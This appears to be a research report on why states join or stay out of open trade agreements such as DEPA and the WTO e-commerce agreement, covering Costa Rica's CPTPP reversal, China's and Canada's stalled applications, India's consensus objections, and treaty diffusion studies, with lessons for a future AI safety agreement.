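| El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay, Thailand | Before mid-January 2026 | None by mid-January 2026 | Application lodged | More than 10 |

Sources disagree on two of the dates, but neither difference affects the comparison. Canada dates its request to 22 May 2022, while Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee Commences Accession Work Group For Canada* (2022) gives 9 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced commencement of accession process of Peru to Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* puts Peru's request three days later than the members do. The members listed the last five applicants in January 2026 without saying when they had applied, so those five have probably waited much longer than ten months.

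Costa Rica's accession is the only one whose stages can all be timed. *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2023) shows that the members took more than nine months to set up a working group. The group needed about 15 months, and the members invited Costa Rica to join in January 2025. Domestic approval and the final formalities took another 20 months, so the members must have extended the six-month window. This last stage, after the members had agreed, was the longest, even though Costa Rica's public bodies expected few changes to their work.

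Peru waited almost a year and a half for a working group, which then took 14 months. The group found that Peru could comply under its existing laws, policies and practices, according to the *Joint Press Release on the Substantive Conclusion of Discussions* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Peru's trade minister, Teresa Mera Gómez, said that membership would strengthen the country's legal framework for digital trade and help small businesses, and that Peru wanted to learn from the members' customs portals and their trials of digital financial services. New Zealand and Costa Rica had also expected to make few changes. The admission test seems to select states that already comply, so it is hard to attribute their good laws to DEPA.

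The two completed accessions are a poor guide to how long a typical applicant will wait. Korea and Costa Rica took 38 months on average, but that average excludes unfinished applications, and China's and Canada's have both passed 50 months. There are also too few cases to tell whether admission is slowing down. Costa Rica took longer than Korea, but it is a smaller country with a smaller trade ministry, and it applied when the members already had three applications to examine.

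### Costa Rica's three decisions

Costa Rica is the most useful case because its government decided on three international agreements in about four months of 2026. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains (Murillo, 2026, *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías*). In September it became a party to DEPA. In October it abandoned its bid for the CPTPP, which would have required far more. Since one country made all three decisions under the same president, differences between countries cannot explain the different outcomes.

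Costa Rica's two trade bids began under its previous president, Rodrigo Chaves, whose government applied to the CPTPP in August 2022 and to DEPA four months later. *De impulsar Transpacífico a ordenar su archivo* (León, 2026) gives the chronology of the CPTPP bid. The members did not invite Costa Rica to negotiate until 2024. Formal talks began in March 2025 and covered the country's offers on goods, services, investment and government contracts. In May 2026 Peru, which led the working group, announced that the talks had substantially concluded. Manuel Tovar, the trade minister at the time, described the CPTPP as the most important trade agreement of all.

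Laura Fernández, a former minister under Chaves, became president days later. She had supported the CPTPP in the campaign, included it in a written government programme, and said in November 2025 that it was a mistake to rule out new treaties.

Support weakened in September 2026, when dairy and cattle farmers began to protest. An opposition deputy organised a forum on the agreement, but the trade ministry declined to take part, saying it would discuss the text only once the treaty reached the legislature. At the forum, farmers learned that the government planned to sign in November. On 24 September President Fernández said that the agreement did not have presidential approval. "I have not even reviewed the draft," she added, according to La Nación's *Laura Fernández sobre adhesión de Costa Rica al Acuerdo Transpacífico*. In early October the 18 deputies of the main opposition party came out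 against the agreement, which put legislative approval in doubt.

On 28 October Fernández announced that Costa Rica would not sign and dismissed the trade minister, Indiana Trejos, who had been celebrating the accession to DEPA forty days earlier. The formal letter to the twelve CPTPP members followed on 13 November. The letter, reproduced in La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*, gives no reason beyond the president's instruction.

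In a televised message, Fernández gave two reasons for rejecting the Trans-Pacific agreement (Villalobos 2026, *Laura Fernández rechaza Acuerdo Transpacífico y despide a ministra de Comercio Exterior*). She said it put at risk thousands of families who live from cattle, dairy farming and small-scale fruit and vegetable growing. She also said the affected sectors had never received the full text, so they could not prepare to compete in a market of 600 million people. The negotiating parties had agreed to keep the terms confidential (Martínez 2026, *Laura Fernández despide a ministra del Comex y no firmará Acuerdo Transpacífico*). Fernández had told Trejos to share them anyway.

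The farmers' expected losses probably mattered more to Fernández than the secrecy of the terms. A president who objected only to the secrecy could have postponed the signature and asked the other governments to let Costa Rica publish the terms, but Fernández ended the bid for good.

*Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse* (Urías, 2026) reports the farm groups' estimates that Australian competition could endanger about 7,000 sugar cane growers and 10,000 cattle farms, New Zealand's dairy exports about 27,000 livestock farms, and Malaysian palm oil some 3,000 families. The groups opposed accession, and no independent study seems to have tested their estimates. The expected gains were more diffuse. Trade treaties already cover nearly all of Costa Rica's exports, and six of the twelve CPTPP members have trade agreements with the country.

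Business groups still wanted the other six: Japan, Australia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Vietnam and Brunei. Rodney Salazar, head of the foreign trade chamber, told La República that depending on a few markets was itself a risk (*Ingreso de Costa Rica al Acuerdo Transpacífico con mercado de 600 millones*, 2026). The national chamber of commerce called the decision a wasted opportunity to attract investment and create jobs (quoted in Villalobos, *Empresarios alertan sobre oportunidades perdidas; agro celebra freno al Transpacífico*, 2026).

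An unofficial explanation is the municipal elections of 2028. Four people connected with the accession process or with a meeting between the president and 46 organisations on 9 October gave it to La Nación anonymously. They said that Chaves, by then a minister in the new government, had been willing to accept the political damage until the elections came closer. The La Nación column *El Acuerdo Transpacífico sacrificado en el altar de las elecciones municipales* made a similar argument and noted that some twenty municipal councils had opposed the treaty. The explanation fits the timing, but the government has not confirmed it, and the sources' own interests in the dispute are unknown.

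The members had spent four years on the application. The British ambassador, Edward Stevens, said that Britain regretted Costa Rica's decision and was still discussing next steps with the country and the other parties (La Nación's *Así reaccionaron países del Acuerdo Transpacífico tras la decisión de Costa Rica*). Former officials warned that the reversal would damage Costa Rica's credibility (La Nación's *Laura Fernández cambia rumbo comercial de Costa Rica*). The reversal may also make members of other agreements more careful about whom they negotiate with, though nobody has yet reported this.

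The three decisions fit the view that governments join agreements that require little of them and avoid those that would hurt identifiable groups. DEPA cuts no tariffs, and no organised group in Costa Rica stood to lose from it. The country's technology chamber welcomed it, and Trejos called accession a milestone (Murillo 2026, *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital*).

But the agreements also differ in other ways, and one country's choices cannot show which difference mattered. DEPA's text had been public since 2020 and applicants take it as it stands, so nobody could complain of secret terms. The legislature had also taken up DEPA before the farmers mobilised. CPTPP accession might have survived with earlier consultation or compensation for dairy farmers. DEPA required less of Costa Rica, but joining it still took 45 months, about as long as finishing the CPTPP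 negotiations.

An AI safety agreement would be closer to DEPA for most states, which have no frontier developers, and closer to the CPTPP for the few that do. Like the farmers, these developers could estimate their losses and would have a strong motive to lobby, while the benefits of safer AI would be spread over everyone. The founders could at least avoid the complaint about secrecy by publishing the full terms before asking anyone to join.

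### China's application

China applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) on 1 November 2021, and the members opened a working group chaired by Chile in August 2022, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group for China* (2022). China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and promised to prepare fully for substantive negotiations, according to China Daily's *China's accession to DEPA broadens opening up in digital trade*. More than four years after China applied, the group has not announced a result. In January 2026 the members mentioned it alongside Canada's and the United Arab Emirates' groups, without commenting on progress.

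Commentators mention data rules most often as the obstacle to China joining DEPA. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" inside the country, and to pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. These requirements conflict with DEPA's data rules unless an exception covers them. In 2024 China's regulator exempted many routine transfers, such as those needed for a hotel booking or an online purchase, but the remaining restrictions are broad.

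China could reply that DEPA's public policy and security exceptions cover these restrictions. The members could answer that the restrictions go further than public policy requires, and that a security exception wide enough to cover China's whole system would leave the rule with little effect. Both arguments are plausible, and the working group's discussions are not public.

The terms also became stricter while China waited, because the Protocol made the data rules enforceable under DEPA. Unlike the founders, China is not a CPTPP party, so it would be making these commitments for the first time.

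A second possible reason for caution is that China, as a member, could block later applicants and any amendment that required the agreement of all the parties. A founder that expected DEPA to need more changes would have reason to make them before admitting China. Similarly, if an AI safety agreement began with soft terms, a major power that joined early could stop the other members from strengthening them.

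The third suggested reason is pressure from Washington. Chile, which chairs China's working group, joined Pax Silica in the same round as Costa Rica. *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China* (Silva, 2026) describes Pax Silica as directed against China. Two of DEPA's five members thus have a new interest in good relations with the United States on AI and chips. No public evidence shows that this has affected China's application, and the talks had already lasted almost four years when Chile joined Pax Silica.

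China's motives are just as uncertain. It applied about six weeks after asking to join the CPTPP, and commentators have suggested that it wanted to influence digital rules, to show openness, or to find an easier way into the same group of countries. Officially, China has cited only cooperation and opening up, which is consistent with all of these motives and with a commercial interest in easier digital trade.

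China's long wait is weak evidence that the members are blocking it, because Canada is still waiting too. The members opened working groups on the two applications within a week of each other, and neither group has finished. Part of the delay may come from the procedure itself, or from trade ministries that have more urgent work.

### Canada's application and its agreement with the EU

Canada gave fuller reasons for applying to join DEPA than most applicants. Global Affairs Canada's *Background* said that joining early would give Canada a chance to shape the agreement's future, and described DEPA as a possible step towards a wider agreement at the WTO. The founders have since rewritten the data rules without Canada, so it has lost part of the benefit of joining early.

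Canada has no obvious legal difficulty with DEPA's data rules, having accepted similar ones in the CPTPP. It already has trade agreements in force with all five DEPA members, so joining would do little to improve its market access. Canada is a familiar partner to the members, and New Zealand chairs the working group on its accession. No government has publicly explained why the group is still at work after more than four years.

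Meanwhile, Canada concluded talks on a digital trade agreement with a much larger partner, the European Union, at a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026 (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026). The two sides still have to sign and ratify it. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*, the agreement sets high-standard digital trade rules while preserving Canada's ability to regulate in areas including privacy, culture, cybersecurity and national security.

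A bilateral negotiation let Canada bargain over the wording, whereas a DEPA applicant must show how it will comply with provisions that others wrote. Culture may be an obstacle. Canadian governments have long insisted on the right to favour Canadian films, music and television, and since 2024 DEPA has required parties not to discriminate against one another's digital products. DEPA exempts broadcasting, but the exemption might not cover streaming services. The Canadian government has not named culture as an obstacle, so this is an inference from Canada's general policy.

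Canada may have put the EU first because the EU has about 450 million people, while DEPA's five members together have fewer than 100 million. Canada can be party to both agreements, and it has not withdrawn its DEPA application. But its decision to finish the EU agreement first suggests that open accession is not enough to make an agreement a priority, even for a government that volunteered to join.

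### The governments that have not applied

The United States, the EU, India and Japan have never applied to join DEPA. Governments seldom explain why they have not applied, so any account of their reasons is a guess based on their conduct elsewhere, and some guesses are better than others.

Japan's absence from DEPA is the easiest to explain. Japan and DEPA's three founders all belong to the CPTPP, which already sets binding rules on data flows between them. DEPA would add cooperation on subjects such as digital identities and AI, which Japan can arrange without a new treaty.

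The EU prefers to write its own texts. It signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore in 2025 and concluded talks on another with South Korea the same year, before turning to Canada. It has long insisted on wording that protects its privacy law, and an applicant to DEPA could not count on getting that wording. Although the EU has not joined DEPA, some of DEPA's ideas have reached it through copying. New Zealand built on DEPA in its free trade agreements with the EU and Britain, according to the *Overview of the DEPA* from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

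India has avoided binding digital trade rules in general. It stayed out of the WTO group that negotiated on e-commerce, and since 2018 its central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data in India. Because India wants to keep its freedom to set such requirements, it has little reason to join an agreement that restricts it.

The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the forerunner of the CPTPP, in 2017 and has not returned. In 2023 it also withdrew its support at the WTO for some of the digital rules it had once promoted. Both decisions suggest that the United States is reluctant to let trade agreements limit domestic policy, but administrations of different parties made them with different aims. Pax Silica shows that the United States is still willing to lead groups of states on AI when it sets the agenda.

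All the applicants saw some benefit in joining DEPA, so their experience cannot show what would persuade a government that saw none. For AI safety, governments that saw none matter more. DEPA's five members host few of the companies that train the most capable models. The United States hosts most of these companies and has never applied, and China's application has been open for more than five years.

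## The e-commerce agreement held up at the World Trade Organization

DEPA has no parent institution, so its founders could start it without anyone else's permission. The governments behind the Agreement on Electronic Commerce instead negotiated at the WTO and then asked all its members to accept the result as a WTO agreement. eTrade for all, a partnership of international organisations, counted 73 WTO members in support of the text in June 2026. A much smaller number of members has kept it out of the WTO's rules since February 2025.

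### Annex 4 and the single objection

The WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, has four annexes. The first three bind every member. Annex 4 holds plurilateral agreements, such as the one on government procurement. When an agreement is listed there, its parties can bring disputes before WTO panels, the WTO's staff (the Secretariat) support its committee, and the Director-General keeps the ratification documents.

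The parties to an agreement can ask for it to be added to Annex 4 at the Ministerial Conference, where all the members' trade ministers meet, or at the General Council, where ambassadors act for the ministers between conferences. Under Article X:9 of the Marrakesh Agreement, members may add it "exclusively by consensus", so the voting rules that they leave unused elsewhere do not apply. A single government can therefore keep an agreement out without showing that the agreement would harm it.

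India has used this power most. The largest proposed plurilateral agreement would simplify procedures for foreign investors and has 131 participating members, 79% of the total. They have tried twelve times to add it to Annex 4 and failed each time, at least once because of India alone, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). India argues that deals among some members undermine a system built for all of them, and that subjects such as investment lie outside the WTO's mandate. The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, gives a more tactical reason, that India fears losing negotiating power. If willing groups can go ahead without India, it has less leverage in other talks, such as those on agriculture.

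### What the negotiators left out

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026), 71 WTO members agreed in December 2017 to explore rules on electronic commerce, and 77 confirmed in January 2019 that they would negotiate them. Australia, Japan and Singapore coordinated the talks. Maciel, in *The WTO Joint Initiative stabilised 'Agreement on Electronic commerce'*, counts 91 participants by the end of the talks, who account for more than 90% of world trade.

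In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for provisions on two of the hardest subjects, the free movement of data across borders and a ban on demanding source code. D. Ravi Kanth, who covers the WTO for the Third World Network, a campaign group that opposes the agreement, blames the Biden administration for their removal. In December 2023, Australia, Japan and Singapore's *WTO Joint Statement Initiative on E-commerce* (2023) announced the "substantial conclusion" of talks, but only on "a number of" rules. The negotiating group reached what it called a stabilised text in July 2024 (WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024)).

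The final text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), has no article on data flows, source code or AI. It has an exception for privacy laws that restrict data transfers, although no article requires a party to allow transfers. Under Article 35, the parties may return to the outstanding subjects later.

The remaining provisions mix firm and soft duties, much like DEPA's. Each party must have measures against online fraud and spam and a legal framework that protects personal data, and must not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions to or from other parties. On cybersecurity, the parties agree only to endeavour to cooperate. In the article on internet access, they recognise some benefits but explicitly take on no obligation to act on them. The title of a publication by Sweden's National Board of Trade, *Important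 but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, is a fair assessment of the outcome. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, called the rules basic but insufficient.

Formal models of coalitions describe a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. China's support for the e-commerce agreement is the best evidence of that trade-off here. China's restrictions on data exports may be holding up its entry to DEPA, but it supported the e-commerce agreement from the first request to add it to Annex 4. It probably would not have done so if the text had included a strong data rule.

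The group dropped difficult subjects from the agreement and still lost some of its members. The United States, Brazil and Turkey did not endorse the text in 2024, and the United States stayed out again in March 2026. Kanth attributes this to objections over the security and data protection exceptions and some procedural points, among other things. The states that intend to apply the agreement account for about 70% of world trade, compared with more than 90% for the negotiators. Dropping a difficult subject can win over only the states for which that subject was the obstacle. The dropped subjects had been American priorities, and the United States had abandoned them for domestic policy reasons, not to bring in other countries.

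### Blocked twice, then applied anyway

The supporters first formally asked to add the agreement to Annex 4 in December 2024, in the WTO's *Incorporation of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into Annex 4* (2024). The General Council failed to reach consensus in February 2025 and again in December 2025. That same month, Jose and Kaukab (2025) set out other ways of putting the agreement into effect in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*.

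On 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the supporters announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves and keep seeking its inclusion in Annex 4. Australia, Japan and Singapore's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-commerce with Interim Arrangements* (2026) puts the group at 66 members, while the European Commission puts it at 67. The declaration lists 40 names, including the European Union. Replacing the EU with its 27 member states makes 66, and counting the EU as well makes 67.

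The parties added a new Interim Arrangements Annex. Because they cannot use the WTO's dispute system for an agreement outside WTO rules, they copied its procedures into their treaty and had a committee of the parties replace the WTO's dispute body. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing party appeals to three arbitrators, who have 90 days to rule. The annex lapses when the agreement enters Annex 4.

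The copied system has a weaker penalty than the original. In an ordinary WTO case, the winner can sometimes retaliate under a different agreement from the one the loser breached, for example by raising tariffs in a dispute about services. The annex replaces every reference to the WTO's agreements with a reference to the e-commerce agreement, so on a plain reading the winner can withhold only benefits under that agreement. The same limit makes DEPA's penalties mild. A party can also leave on 60 days' notice.

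One of those benefits became more valuable in 2026. For years WTO members had renewed a temporary promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. They failed to renew it at Yaoundé, where Brazil opposed a four-year extension, so parties to the e-commerce agreement would have a guarantee that outsiders lack. This is a weak club benefit, however, because WTO members must generally give every other member the best treatment they give to any, and a party that charged duties only on outsiders' downloads would invite a complaint. States can also get the guarantee elsewhere. In May the United States launched its own pact on duty-free transmissions with 19 members, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*.

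Joining the e-commerce agreement is easier than joining DEPA. Any WTO member may accept it by depositing a document, and the existing parties have no vote. Developing countries can postpone any provision they choose for up to five years and extend that by two. A party can refuse to apply the agreement with another party, but only when one of them joins. A similar clause could suit an AI agreement in which members exchange sensitive reports, because a state could withhold its reports from a rival without blocking the rival's entry.

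### Whose Director-General?

The participants left Annex 4 aside but kept some of the services that come with it. They named the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as depositary, the official who receives and records ratifications, and provided for the Secretariat to service the agreement. On 10 June 2026 Okonjo-Iweala sent out certified copies of the text, and protests followed. Kanth (2026), in *WTO: DG accused of legitimising "illegal" JSI E-Commerce Agreement*, reports that the Secretariat's defence relied on customary international law, United Nations practice, and the absence of any WTO rule preventing the Director-General from acting as depositary for other agreements.

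India replied with a list of written questions, which Kanth (2026) quotes at length in *WTO: India confronts DG & ECA participants*. They amount to a serious legal case. The Marrakesh Agreement makes the Director-General depositary for the WTO's own agreements, including those in Annex 4, but members had twice declined to add this one to Annex 4. Article VI:4 forbids WTO staff to take instructions from any authority outside the organisation, and India argued that a subset of members acting without the rest is such an authority. India also asked what made the new committee a WTO body, since it will report to the General Council every year as if it were one.

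These articles reflect a broader argument that the consensus rule protects nobody if a group can fail to win consensus and still get the organisation's staff, arbitrators and name. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand trade law academic quoted in Kanth's June article, warned that members would have no reason to follow Article X:9 again, that the WTO's subject matter would have no boundary, and that the most powerful members would gain at the expense of developing countries. Without the consensus rule, a small state has few ways to stop a large group from changing an institution that the small state belongs to and helps pay for. The objectors also point out that the participants had an easy alternative. The Third World Network noted in May that they could have named one or more states as depositary, as DEPA's founders did with New Zealand.

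The General Council took up the dispute on 14 and 15 July. Pakistan objected to the use of WTO institutions without consulting the members, not to the agreement's content, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India spoke of precedents with "fundamental ramifications". The United States and Brazil, which do not usually oppose plurilateral deals, also questioned the agreement's status, and the United States said it was not a WTO agreement. Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala said that certifying the text complied fully with international law, but urged the participants to settle their position with the other members.

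The United States was open to agreements among small groups of countries. It had launched its own pact two months earlier, and in March its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had recommended temporary agreements among some members that would not need full consensus. It seems to have objected mainly to the e-commerce agreement's label and its use of WTO institutions. The participants had invited the objection to the label by calling their text "the WTO Agreement on E-commerce" in their press release.

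The EU (2026) gave the participants' reply in its speech, arguing that no WTO rule stops members from bringing an agreement into force before it enters Annex 4. It said that the agreement creates no obligations for outsiders, that any member may join, and that any member could attend the plenary meetings where the participants negotiated it. The EU added that the WTO can stay relevant only if the rules its members negotiate can take effect.

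This reply is convincing on the main point, since states are free to make treaties with one another and the objectors have not identified a WTO rule that forbids this one. The objection about the depositary also seems weak, because the job is largely clerical. The Secretariat's role is harder to defend. The whole membership pays for the staff and directs their work, and the lack of a rule against using them is weak justification when some members have refused permission. The EU's speech did not address this point.

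The group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September. The replies did not settle the matter, and the General Council's October meeting ended without decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### India's conditions

Meanwhile, on 16 September, India circulated "guiding principles" for developing safeguards that would apply before plurilateral agreements could enter the WTO framework. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), the paper does not specify the eventual safeguards, so nobody can yet test an agreement against them. Days earlier, a summit of the BRICS group, which includes China and Brazil, had recognised the need for "appropriate pathways" for plurilateral initiatives.

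Specialists disagree about whether India is softening its position or only wants to look more conciliatory. There is reason to suspect the latter, since India repeated its hard line in a paper as recently as December 2025 and put the new principles into the slow negotiations on WTO reform. But India is under pressure, because 94 developing economies support the investment agreement it blocks, and it sees itself as a defender of developing countries.

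India is also less isolated on the principle than the voting suggests. In October the 64-member African, Caribbean and Pacific group argued that plurilateral talks must stay within the WTO's mandate and are not a fallback when consensus fails. Forty of those members take part in the investment agreement, so governments can evidently want a particular deal and still distrust a general permission to bring such deals into the WTO.

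### Forty-five acceptances

The e-commerce agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th member deposits its acceptance. The WTO does not appear to have published a count of acceptances by early December 2026, and nobody has announced that the agreement is in force. In June Singapore's ambassador, Tan Hung Seng, called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for reaching 45.

The EU's acceptance will count as 27. Only 45 other governments have joined either the 2024 request or the 2026 declaration, so all of them would have to ratify without the EU, but 18 would be enough with it. The group avoided India's veto, but this way of counting gives the EU something close to one. In July 2026 the European Commission was still asking the EU's governments to approve the agreement, and the European Parliament has to consent first. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*, reports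 that Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027, so it has yet to ratify.

### An existing institution or a new one

The attempt to add the e-commerce agreement to Annex 4 delayed it by about 20 months, from the stabilised text of July 2024 to the declaration of March 2026. The agreement will have no parties until it enters into force, whereas DEPA already has five.

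The group did gain a good deal from negotiating at the WTO. The talks brought in governments, among them Benin, Mongolia and Laos, that a new club of rich countries might never have invited. The parties also adopted a tested dispute procedure and an existing pool of arbitrators, and they may gain access to stronger penalties if the agreement enters Annex 4.

Founders of an AI safety agreement could get some of these advantages without waiting. They could negotiate in meetings open to every state, copy an existing body's procedures, and write a standalone treaty with a state as depositary and a clause for moving into a larger institution later. The e-commerce group adopted roughly this design only after two refusals at the WTO. But if the larger institution decides by consensus and the United States and China are members, either of them could block the move.

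## What statistical studies say about joining and complying

DEPA has five members and the e-commerce agreement has no parties yet. These are too few cases for statistics, so the statistical evidence comes from other treaties. Researchers have counted the digital clauses in hundreds of trade agreements, modelled the spread of more than a thousand investment treaties, and argued for years over whether one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) changes what governments do.

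### Clauses spread faster than membership

The University of Lucerne's TAPED dataset records what trade agreements say on digital subjects. Its researchers check each text for a long list of items and mark each commitment as hard or soft. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) reports that 214 of the 432 agreements concluded between January 2000 and November 2023 have digital provisions, and 122 have a whole digital chapter. Of the 49 agreements concluded since January 2020, 44 have digital provisions. Negotiators now include them almost by default, although the paper describes the commitments as still shallow.

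Clauses on AI are newer and rarer. *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (IPS, 2025), an article by staff of the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, reports that 16 agreements mentioned AI by January 2025, or about 2.5% of the world's trade agreements. The first was between China and Mauritius in 2019. Most trade agreements are older than that, so AI clauses are more common in new agreements than the percentage suggests. TAPED added about one agreement a month between 2020 and 2023. At that pace, perhaps a fifth of the agreements signed since 2019 mention AI, but this estimate is rough because the two counts may use different rules.

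Sixteen agreements in about six years is still a much faster rate than DEPA's two accessions in six and a half years. Governments mostly spread digital rules by writing new agreements that reuse old wording, as New Zealand did with DEPA's wording.

Counting clauses does not show where they came from, however. Of the 16 agreements, 14 come from the Asia-Pacific region, and a few governments, such as Singapore and Australia, appear repeatedly. The agreements' clauses may be alike because the same officials wrote them, or because everyone was working from the same international principles. Nine of the 14 have provisions specifically on AI. Six of those refer to recognised frameworks without naming any, while Britain's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore each name one. This suggests that the wording depends on who is negotiating, but three agreements are weak evidence.

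Copying also seems to spread subjects better than firm duties. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on five subjects that matter to AI: privacy, data flows, open government data, the location of computers, and data infrastructure. On each subject, an agreement earned up to five points each for how fully it treated the subject, how central the rules were to the text, and how binding the language was. The agreements came to cover the same subjects sooner than they came to make equally firm promises. The firmest rules covered data flows and where companies may keep their computers. A small group of countries wrote the templates, and most of the others adopted them.

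The index counts its three scores equally, so an agreement can gain points when negotiators move a vague clause into a more prominent chapter, even though no state accepts a new duty. None of the five subjects labelled AI-relevant is about testing models, reporting incidents or protecting model weights. The studies therefore show that a clause recognising the importance of AI safety could spread quickly through copying, but they give little reason to expect the same of a clause obliging states to regulate developers.

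### Competitors and outsiders

Copying explains how treaty wording spreads, but not why governments want to sign. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) examines why they sign bilateral investment treaties. In these treaties a government, usually of a poorer country, promises to treat foreign investors fairly and to accept international arbitration if they complain. Developing countries backed UN resolutions against similar rules in the 1960s and 1970s, but later accepted such rules one by one. In the 1990s governments signed more than a hundred of these treaties a year.

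The proposed explanation is competition. A company that could build a factory in any of several similar countries will prefer one that has promised to protect it, so when one country signs, its rivals come under pressure to follow. The rivals might do better if they all refused. Caribbean states tried to coordinate by agreeing on guidelines for what to concede, but Jamaica signed several treaties that broke them.

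To test the idea, the study estimated how likely each of about 6,800 pairs of countries was to sign its first treaty in a given year between 1958 and 2000. It then tested whether that chance rose with the number of treaties the poorer country's competitors already had. It defined competitors in three ways: as countries that exported to the same markets, exported the same products, or had similar workforces and infrastructure.

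Signing increased with competitors' treaties under all three definitions of a competitor, most strongly when competitors were countries with the same export products. Under that definition, each extra treaty in the competitors' average raised a country's yearly rate of signing by 11% (a hazard ratio of 1.11). The effect compounds, and by the late 1990s a country whose competitors averaged 15 treaties was almost 20 percentage points more likely to sign than one whose competitors had none.

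Two other results support the explanation. Countries that exported mainly fuel and minerals signed at a lower rate, as one would expect, since a mining company has far fewer sites to choose from than a clothing manufacturer. Governments also did not follow countries that merely shared their religion, language or colonial past.

Some of the evidence does not fit the theory. Countries with a better reputation for law and order signed more often, although they had less need to reassure investors. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF also signed more often, perhaps under pressure. The theory also does not explain the treaties that pairs of very poor countries signed around 2000, when neither side had much capital to invest in the other. The study found no clear evidence that the treaties brought in more investment, so governments may have competed by giving up powers for little in return.

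Competition between governments for investment helped investment treaties spread because the treaties benefited companies. It would probably discourage governments from joining an AI safety agreement, because safety duties impose costs on companies. A government that hopes to attract data centres or AI laboratories might stay out to look more welcoming than its neighbours. Competition would favour joining only if members gained a benefit that non-members did not, such as easier access to a large market.

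When two countries cut tariffs for each other, exporters in a third country lose sales there and press their own government to obtain the same terms. Political scientists Leonardo Baccini and Andreas Dür tested this in *The New Regionalism and Policy Interdependence* (2012) on agreements among 167 countries between 1990 and 2007, and found that competition for market access was a major reason the agreements multiplied. Exclusion creates such pressure only if it hurts someone who can lobby. DEPA cuts no tariffs, so few exporters outside it have reason to press their governments to join.

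### The selection problem

Most states that join a treaty keep their promises. In the early 1990s, many scholars took this as a sign that treaties work well even without penalties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance was high but argued that this didn't show much, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They argued that when a treaty does require a real change, states have more reason to cheat and enforcement matters more.

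Suppose 30 of 100 states already have a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents, and a treaty then requires such a law.

- In the first case, only those 30 states join. All of the members comply and none of the 70 outsiders has the law. Comparing members with outsiders gives a gap of 100 percentage points, but the treaty has changed nothing.
- In the second case, the same 30 join along with ten others, which pass the law because of the treaty. Again all of the members comply and none of the 60 outsiders has the law. The gap is still 100 points, but this time the treaty has changed the law in ten states.

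Compliance rates cannot distinguish the two cases, because that requires an estimate of what members would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call this a selection problem because the member states chose to join. It is especially serious for DEPA, whose admission test favours states that already comply.

### One IMF rule and four estimates

The fullest statistical debate on this problem is about Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, which governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to do. The rule is convenient for research because governments choose when to accept it and can't formally withdraw, and the IMF neither rewards them for accepting nor punishes them for not accepting.

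The political scientist Beth Simmons began the debate in 2000 with yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26% of the years observed, and the others in about 76%. After controlling for measurable differences between the countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, Simmons found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Simmons attributed this to reputation, arguing that a government that breaks a legal promise loses more credibility with markets than one that changes an ordinary policy.

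Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. This fits the IMF's practice of pressing governments to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Governments that never signed were more restrictive throughout.

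Controls for growth or loans cannot remove this bias if the cause is something that nobody measures, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together. In simplified form:

- tendency to sign = measured factors + μ
- tendency to restrict = measured factors + effect of the treaty + ε

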